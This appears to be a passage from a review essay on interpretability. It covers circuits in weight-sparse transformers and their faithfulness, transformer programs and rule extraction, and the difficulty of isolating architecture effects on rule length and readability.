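| Part of the circuit | String opened with `("` | String opened with `('` |
|---|---|---|
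| Neuron 1, "is this an opening mark?" | positive | positive |
| Neuron 2, "which mark?" | positive | negative |
| Attention head, with neuron 1 as key and neuron 2 as value | adds a positive value to the last token | adds a negative value to the last token |
| Prediction | `")` | `')` |

The query is nearly constant, so the head gives most weight to whichever token neuron 1 marks. The circuit amounts to the rule "if the opening mark was double, close with a double mark; if it was single, close with a single mark". It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of these play no part in the task.

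One node in this circuit also distinguishes quote types outside the task. In ordinary code, its activation is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues chose it as a favourable example, and other nodes respond to several unrelated things.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another tests whether the average exceeds a threshold. This is an unreliable way to count because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets make up 10% of 20 tokens but only 2% of 100, which is less than one bracket among 20. The rule therefore predicts that the network will close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that stray opening brackets in a comment can make it close a flat list with too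 many. Both predictions held for the complete network. Dense networks of similar ability also made errors on long lists. These tests are better evidence of fidelity than the circuit's low error, because they use inputs that played no part in finding the circuit.

### Sparsity and width, varied separately

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense networks that predict code equally well. At any given task error, the dense networks' circuits had about 16 times as many edges. Part of this gap comes from how they count edges, because the method removes nodes but never single edges. Ten neurons that take the same ten inputs therefore have 100 edges in a dense network and perhaps ten in a sparse one.

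In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on simple English stories but counted nodes instead. The sparse networks again had smaller circuits on two tasks that both involve choosing a pronoun to match a name. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one, and those were only modestly smaller. Sparse training therefore usually leads to smaller circuits, but a factor of 16 probably overstates the difference for someone who reads a circuit node by node.

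The number of non-zero weights and the total number of weights had different effects:

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer non-zero weights, same total | worse | smaller |
| Larger total, same number of non-zero weights | better | smaller |

Gao and colleagues increased the total by widening the layers without adding more, so the second row shows the effect of width. If a network's width doubles while its number of non-zero weights stays the same, each unit has half as many connections on average. In the tree-regularisation experiments, by contrast, wider networks generally needed longer trees, but those networks gained non-zero weights as they grew, so the two results are compatible.

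Edge counts also don't measure how easily a circuit's nodes fit into a rule. A node fits most easily if only its being on or off matters, so Gao and colleagues replaced every node in a circuit with a step between two values and measured how much the error rose. The results were noisy, but the error generally rose less in wider networks with the same number of non-zero weights, and in networks of the same size with more non-zero weights. Removing weights thus made circuits smaller but their nodes harder to turn into yes-or-no conditions, as González and colleagues had also seen in pruned tanh networks. A node with several levels can still be clear. For example, one in the bracket circuit has three levels, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

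### Whether a circuit describes the network

Drori found four signs that pruning can produce a circuit the network doesn't use. The simplest comes from a nonsense task, in which the right continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The network had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes. In other circuits, nodes changed their meaning once the rest of the network was turned off. One node that responded to male names in the full network responded to female names in the circuit. Another circuit had lost the attention pattern that the full network used to find the name.

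The last sign comes from testing the circuits on new inputs. Prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the network had to continue with "him". The two names in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. That method fails when both names have the same gender. Drori pruned the network 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target error. On same-gender prompts, the full network was right 81% of the time, but many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun.

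One possible explanation, from a reader's comment on the post, is that with enough nodes to choose from, pruning can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel out. Drori describes another loophole, which arises because transformers rescale their values before the final prediction. Removing nodes makes the values smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left. When he fixed the scale at its level in the full network, circuits became much larger.

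These results only partly apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but, he suspects, less faithful ones. Gao and colleagues also checked that deleting a circuit from the full network badly damages performance on the task, but they concede that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text. Drori blames the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. It is still unknown whether sparse networks would have smaller circuits under a method that rewards faithfulness.

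Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided much of this problem by changing one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program that identifies those places. For one weight, the places were near words such as "called" and "shouted". The program passes if, on new text, restoring the weight only at the places it identifies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. Programs that select more than half of the text don't count.

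| Network | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories by Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because those networks have the same design and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a short description. But in each sparse network, at least 85% of the non-zero weights tested had no short description that passed.

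### Few active units instead of few weights

Limiting the number of active neurons is a different kind of sparsity from limiting the number of non-zero weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer. For each token, only the eight neurons with the largest outputs stay active. To score a neuron, a language model describes the passages that activate it most. It then uses that description to judge which of 20 new passages activate the neuron, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

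| Network | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Dense, same prediction error | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 56.5% |

Sparsity raised the score by about 20 percentage points at equal width, while making a dense network 32 times as wide raised it by about ten. Each score comes from 100 neurons in one network, and all the networks used the same random seed, so other starting weights might change the smaller differences. Sparsity made prediction worse, but greater width offset this. The researchers estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the error constant.

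### The cost, and a link to dense networks

Weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of equal ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so they gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues therefore doubt that such networks will ever match the most capable models. Reading each of three circuits also took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen those three because they looked simple.

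Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses weight-sparse transformers with about 416 million weights to predict steps in formal proofs. At most 90% of those weights are zero, so at least about 42 million are non-zero.

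Because existing language models are dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to train a sparse network as a stand-in for one. They connected the two networks with "bridges", which translate one network's values into values for the other before every attention and feedforward layer. Training rewards the sparse network when a computation that starts in one network and crosses a bridge to finish in the other gives nearly the same predictions as the dense network alone.

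They tested this on the quotation-mark task. While the dense network read a double-quoted string, they moved the sparse network's node for the type of mark towards its value for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense network's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense network evidently holds this information in a form that they could change through the bridge. But two tests on hand-picked nodes in four-layer networks can't establish that the dense network follows the same steps as the sparse circuit.

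### Transformers that convert into programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts what each part of a transformer can do, so that a program can translate the trained network into Python. Named variables, each with a fixed number of possible values, replace the list of numbers for each token. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. For each query value, it accepts exactly one key value and copies the value variable from the nearest token with that key. A feedforward layer reads two variables and works as a lookup table, which has 64 rows if each variable has eight possible values.

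One such network learned to read alternating letters and digits and, given a final letter, to output the digit that followed it earlier. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. The program uses two heads, the first of which copies the previous token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Copied by the first head | – | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

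The second head takes the final "a", finds the position where the first head copied an "a", and outputs the token there. Together, the two heads implement the rule "output the token whose predecessor equals the current letter". The program was correct on every test sequence.

Because choices such as which variable to read are all-or-nothing, Friedman and colleagues train a probability for each option, sharpen these probabilities during training, and finally keep the most probable option for each choice. The Python program then computes exactly what the network does, so its fidelity is 100% by design and only its accuracy and readability remain to be evaluated.

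On five of seven artificial tasks, including sorting and checking brackets, the best programs were over 99% accurate. On listing symbols in order of frequency, the best program was only 75.7% accurate. Inputs had at most eight symbols, or 16 for brackets. Accuracy fell on longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting it was more than 50 percentage points below a standard transformer's. At finding names of people, places and organisations in news reports, the program did slightly better than a standard transformer, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5.

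The programs could also be long. One for sorting had about 300 lines, not counting the weights of its final step, and relied partly on rules of thumb. For example, one head checks for a 1 when filling an early position and for a 4 when filling a later one. A person can write a sorting program for a transformer with two layers and one head, but the most accurate learned version used three layers with eight heads each. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training, since perfect programs exist for many of the tasks where it failed to find one. They also acknowledge that larger programs may not be easy to understand, a weakness that truth-table networks shared.

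### Rules for attention in an ordinary language model

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues later tried to extract rules from GPT-2 small, an early language model that was not designed for the purpose. They describe features instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a layer's values, finds these features by rewriting the values as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Features may not always be necessary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the feedforward layers of language models give equally sparse descriptions.

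The rules for attention features take three forms:

- A *skip-gram rule* activates a feature when one thing appears anywhere earlier and another appears now, such as "If" followed later by "then".
- An *absence rule* suppresses a feature. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- A *counting rule* depends on how often something appears. One feature tends to respond more strongly when the word "games" occurs several times.

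The first two can be read from the weights. For a given output feature, the method selects the 100 input features that promote it most when a head attends to them. For each of those, it selects the 100 features of the current token that most increase the head's attention to it. The method then ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs by their effect on the output feature in a small set of examples. The final description is a DNF with two conditions per clause, in which the output feature is active if any of the top pairs is present.

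About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Descriptions of features in higher layers needed more rules and had lower fidelity. Absence rules were also more common in higher layers, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for the first layer, over a quarter of features in one place and over a third in another. The researchers found only a few examples of counting rules.

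The test probably overstates fidelity. Half of its examples were the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and half were random texts that don't activate it. Random text seldom contains cases where a skip-gram rule would wrongly predict activity, such as a Twitter address for the web-address feature. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of the examples that match a skip-gram rule also contain something that suppresses the feature.

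Depth also affects what the rules refer to. In the first layer, input features correspond to particular words, so anyone can check a rule against a sentence. In later layers, the conditions are features that need a description, like the hidden units in Odense's final-layer rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's features may partly explain the lower fidelity in those layers. If so, better features could give shorter rules for the same network.

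## Why the effect of structure is hard to isolate

Rules for the later layers of a language model may be longer because of the layers themselves or because of the features the rules refer to. Most comparisons of network designs leave similar doubts about the cause. The table gives one or two studies for each kind of network.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Extraction method | Measure | Networks |
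|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | task | two layers of five ReLU units | exact conversion, two approximate methods | number of rules, fidelity | 100 per task |
| González and colleagues | pruning, polarisation | original layers, target functions | DeepRED | conditions, accuracy on unseen inputs | 20, each in three versions |
| Odense and d'Avila Garcez | tanh or ReLU, training with or without labels | layer sizes, digit images | one M-of-N rule per unit | error, complexity in DNF | 3 in the main experiment |
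| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | five recurrent designs | parameter count, perfect training accuracy | clustering | accuracy of the automaton | 10 per design and grammar |
| Dave and colleagues | four recurrent designs, hidden size | grammars | clustering, L\* | accuracy, number of states | 10 per setting |
| Wu and colleagues | strength of penalty, width | type of network, task | decision tree | AUC, path length | 1 reported per setting |
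| Leandro | training method | six tasks | formulas read from weights | accuracy, runs that reached whole numbers | 10 per method and task |
| Zhong and colleagues | attention strength, width | addition task, perfect accuracy | comparison with two formulas | fit of each formula | many |
| Gao and colleagues | non-zero weights, total weights | number of layers, training text | pruning to a circuit | edges at a fixed task error | several sizes |

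Nguyen and colleagues trained the most networks per task but never changed the structure. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared designs, but with only one network of each kind. Dave and colleagues came closest to a full comparison, with several sizes, two extraction methods and ten networks per setting. However, their networks differed in accuracy, so they hadn't all learned the same function. The studies also measure length in different units, such as rules, states, tests on a path and edges, so their results can't be pooled to find out whether a feature such as width matters in general.

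### A different design usually learns a different function

A change in structure can affect the extracted rules by changing how the network computes its answers or by changing the answers themselves. A tree penalty, for instance, restricts the decision boundary, so the shorter tree describes a different function.

Comparing only networks of equal accuracy doesn't solve this. Two networks that are each right on 95% of cases can disagree on as many as 10%, if they make their mistakes on different cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image network, changing only the random seed, which sets random choices such as the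 starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

Yet two copies disagreed on average on 16% of those standard images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Rules that reproduced one copy perfectly would therefore have an average fidelity to another copy of 84% on the standard images and 49% on ObjectNet. Copies of a larger network that was 86.2% accurate disagreed on 6% of the standard images and 25% of ObjectNet. Those copies all started from the same pre-trained weights, so their closer agreement may not be due to size.

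In a simpler example from the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that a model can use any one of them, and each model used a different selection from these groups. The models did about equally well on new data from British people, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135, so a model's performance on the British data was almost no help in predicting how well it would do on the other group. Rules extracted from these models would name different variants, even if the extraction method made no mistakes.

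El Mekkaoui and colleagues list a measure called consistency, which compares the predictions of rules extracted after different training sessions. Schaaf and colleagues in effect measured it when they found that the trees from ten income networks all gave the same prediction in only 82% of cases. Consistency doesn't compare the conditions in the rules, so it can't distinguish two rules that differ only in which variant they use if those variants always occur together in the group of people being tested.

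Variation between training runs also determines how many networks a comparison needs. ECLAIRE's rule counts on the XOR task had a standard deviation of 16. Suppose that two designs have this much variation and truly differ by ten rules on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a study would need about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 16² / 10² ≈ 40

networks of each design. With ten of each, the chance is a little under 30%.

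Some comparisons avoid the problem by using networks that give the same answers, such as the hand-built and trained parity networks, or the networks that add numbers with the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

### The extraction method may be at fault

El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 81 extraction methods in the papers they reviewed. The decompositional methods may fail on a network that spreads each concept over many units, even if a short description of the network exists.

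Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude from their results on inner layers that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. Their experiments support the narrower claim that a single M-of-N rule over individual units often can't describe a unit in those layers both briefly and faithfully. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the right intermediate terms may be patterns of activity across groups of units, which this kind of rule has no terms for.

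The same difficulty arises with the recurrent networks, where clustering and L\* gave automata of very different sizes from the same set of networks. A study that used only one of these methods would be misleading about how long the descriptions have to be. Wang and colleagues used only clustering in 2018 and left other methods for later. They call it an open question how to extract automata from LSTMs and GRUs, the designs that failed on grammars 5 and 6. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) reports fidelity tests of several recurrent designs, but on grammars 3, 4 and 7.

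Some extraction methods also require a special architecture or training procedure, so they can't be used to compare those networks with ordinary ones. Bologna's method, for example, needs a first layer of step-like units. Studies that use the same main method can still differ in the last step, removing redundant rules, and so could report rule sets of different lengths for the same network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that papers often pay little attention to this step.

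### The task limits how short the rules can be

Describing the parity of eight inputs in DNF takes at least 128 clauses, whatever the architecture of the network that computes it. If the rules extracted from two designs both reach such a minimum, they will be the same length, even if one design was much easier to extract from.

Vilone and Longo (2021) give an example with more classes in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 15 data sets and applied five pedagogical methods. One task was to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet. TREPAN, with its trees limited to a size of 15, returned four rules for this task. Four rules can name at most four letters, so fidelity was inevitably low, at 14.8%.

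The task can also influence the choice of architecture. Vilone and Longo searched for the best width and activation function separately for each data set. The network that detects whether a room is occupied had two units per hidden layer, and the one that recognises a person's activity had 256. One extraction method, C4.5Rule-PANE, produced 397 rules for the first and 91,562 for the second. But the first task has two possible answers and the second has eleven, so the difference in rule counts is not strong evidence that wide networks need more rules.

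Even the shortest correct description can depend on how the researchers prepared the data. In 2017, Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks only on strings with at least three symbols. The automata for grammars 3, 4 and 7 should have 5, 4 and 5 states, but the extracted automata had 6, 5 and 7. The extra states were needed to enforce the minimum length, which was part of the data but not of the grammars. A reader who didn't know this could easily have blamed the networks or the clustering for the extra states.

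### Depth, width and training success change together

Suppose a network has ten inputs, one output and one hidden layer of 100 units. To find out what adding a second hidden layer does, a researcher has to decide what else to keep constant.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Hidden units in total | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 | 1,201 |
| Two, with the same width | 100 | 200 | 11,301 |
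| Two, with the same total number of units | 50 | 100 | 3,151 |
| Two, with about the same number of parameters | 29 | 58 | 1,219 |

The change in the second row multiplies the number of parameters by more than nine. The change in the last row keeps that number nearly constant but leaves a decompositional method with 42 fewer units to describe. A study that makes only one of these comparisons can't show that depth alone caused the result.

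Training time also makes the effect of structure hard to isolate. In the 2017 experiments, recurrent networks with more hidden units needed fewer passes through the data to classify every test string correctly. On grammar 5, networks trained for up to 750 passes still made many mistakes, and clustering gave the wrong automaton. After 800 passes, both the network and the automaton were correct. If researchers stopped all their networks after the same number of passes, those with fewer hidden units might seem harder to describe only because they hadn't finished learning. Training every network to the same accuracy avoids this, but it excludes networks that never reach that accuracy, and some designs may fail to reach it more often than others.

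### Measures of rule quality disagree

Vilone and Longo scored every rule set on eight measures. The table shows four of them for the task of predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Robustness measures how stable the rules' answers are under small changes to the input that don't affect the network's answer.

| Method | Fidelity | Robustness | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
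| C4.5Rule-PANE | 97.9% | 99.96% | 1,152 | 16.5 |
| TREPAN | 90.0% | 79.5% | 9 | 4.6 |
| RxREN | 69.7% | 75.5% | 4 | 1.0 |
| REFNE | 47.7% | 100% | 822 | 2.0 |
| RxNCM | 29.9% | 50.6% | 2 | 1.0 |

The most faithful rule set is also the longest, and the one with the fewest rules is the least faithful. REFNE has perfect robustness but agrees with the network less than half the time.

A rule set can score well on some measures and still be of little use. On a chess data set, REFNE found no rules that met the required fidelity and returned an empty set. This set received the best possible score on four of the eight measures because it had no rules, no conditions and no overlap between rules, and small changes to the input couldn't affect it. On credit-card data, RxREN returned a single rule that covered every customer and so always gave the same answer. Its fidelity was 92.5%, compared with 94.2%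 for the 2,885 rules from C4.5Rule-PANE.

Vilone and Longo then used a Friedman test, which checks whether any method ranks consistently higher or lower than the others across the eight measures. They found a significant difference on only one of the 15 data sets (p = 0.033), which could easily be chance with so many tests. They also report a statistic of -1,414 for a test over all the data sets, which must be an error because this statistic can't be negative.

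The methods can differ in performance even though none wins overall. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on every data set but always came fourth or fifth for the number of rules, so its good and bad ranks partly cancelled out. The same could happen in a comparison of network designs. Comparing the length of the rules at a fixed fidelity is more informative. So is varying the penalty on length and comparing the whole range of results, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez did.

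### Whether people find shorter rules easier

The number of rules or conditions is only an indirect measure of readability. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how well people could use different kinds of rules. They wrote rule sets by hand about the food or medicine that would suit imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one input would alter the result. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long.

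| Change to the rules | Effect on time, medicine | Effect on time, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more item in each conclusion | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more defined concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out where they occur instead of named | -13.0 s | -7.9 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

Length slowed people down, but new concepts slowed them down more. Going from two lines to ten added about nine seconds, and going from one concept to five added about 24. Repetition had no significant effect. According to the paper's text, length had a significant effect only in the food experiment, but in its table of p-values, the significant effect is in the medicine experiment instead. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants had been told to put accuracy before speed.

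Decompositional methods can shorten rules by keeping hidden units as named concepts. Trieu and Son's program does this, and it reduces eight-input parity from 1,024 conditions to 28. But Lage and colleagues found that people were slower when they had to look up a named concept than when they read it written out in place, so counting conditions may underestimate how hard a chain of rules is to follow. Their rule sets had at most five concepts, however, and the experiment is not a reason to prefer 1,024 conditions to 28. The concepts were also new to the participants. Lage and colleagues cite Schmid and colleagues (2016), who found that intermediate concepts people recognise sometimes made rules quicker to use.

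Lage and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting findings about the best form. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people preferred decision tables for credit scoring and used them more accurately than other forms. Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that people preferred trees to tables in games. Hayete and Bienkowska (2004) found that people preferred trees that test one input at a time to those that test weighted sums, which is a disadvantage for the exact conversion of ReLU networks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) found that longer explanations of house prices made a model's output harder to predict, but Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that larger models can sometimes be easier to understand.

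Readability also depends on what the reader wants to know. In Lage and colleagues' study, participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a changed input than to predict a recommendation, and made more mistakes. Someone who uses rules to learn what would change a loan decision may therefore need a simpler set than someone who only wants to predict the decision.

### A controlled experiment

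A better test of structure would start with target rules the researchers choose. Boolean functions of ten inputs would be suitable, because a program can check a network on all 1,024 input combinations. The targets should include parity, M-of-N rules and functions with a short DNF, so that no single rule language has an advantage on every target.

The researchers would then train networks with, say, one, two and four hidden layers at several widths. They would match some networks by number of parameters and others by total number of units. The main comparison would include only networks that are correct on all 1,024 combinations, so they would all compute the same function, and the accuracy of the extracted rules would equal their fidelity. The researchers should also report how many networks fail, since that may depend on the design.

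The researchers would apply several extraction methods to every network, including at least one pedagogical method as a control. Given the same queries, the pedagogical method should extract identical rules from every network, so any difference would reveal an error in the experiment. Differences between the rules extracted by a decompositional method would come from how the networks compute the function, or from chance. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers would train about 40 networks per design and extract rules from each several times, using a different sample of inputs each time. They would compare the length of the rules at fixed levels of fidelity.

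A second set of networks would train on only half of the combinations, so different designs could learn different functions. If deeper networks produced longer rules in this set but not in the first, the likely cause would be differences in the functions they learned. Finally, people who don't know which design produced a rule set would use it to answer questions like those in Lage and colleagues' study.

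Researchers have done most of these things separately. González and colleagues used known functions and trained their networks on every input combination, but always with three hidden layers. Dave and colleagues varied the hidden size and trained ten networks per setting. Vilone and Longo applied five extraction methods, but trained five networks per data set and kept only the most accurate. Lage and colleagues tested readers on rules that didn't come from a network. None of these studies gave readers rules extracted from networks of different designs.

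Such an experiment would still provide little evidence of how large the effect is on real tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that for real data, nobody may know the correct automaton, or whether one exists. Two medical networks that agree on all the available records could also differ on new patients. A hospital choosing between a shallow and a deep network is affected by differences in the functions they compute too, which the main comparison deliberately removes.

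Labeling real patient records with a known rule would come closer to real conditions. It would preserve the correlations between measurements, which allow equally accurate networks to rely on different measurements. However, the labels would still follow a short rule, whereas real diagnoses may depend on many weak regularities that no short rule can capture.
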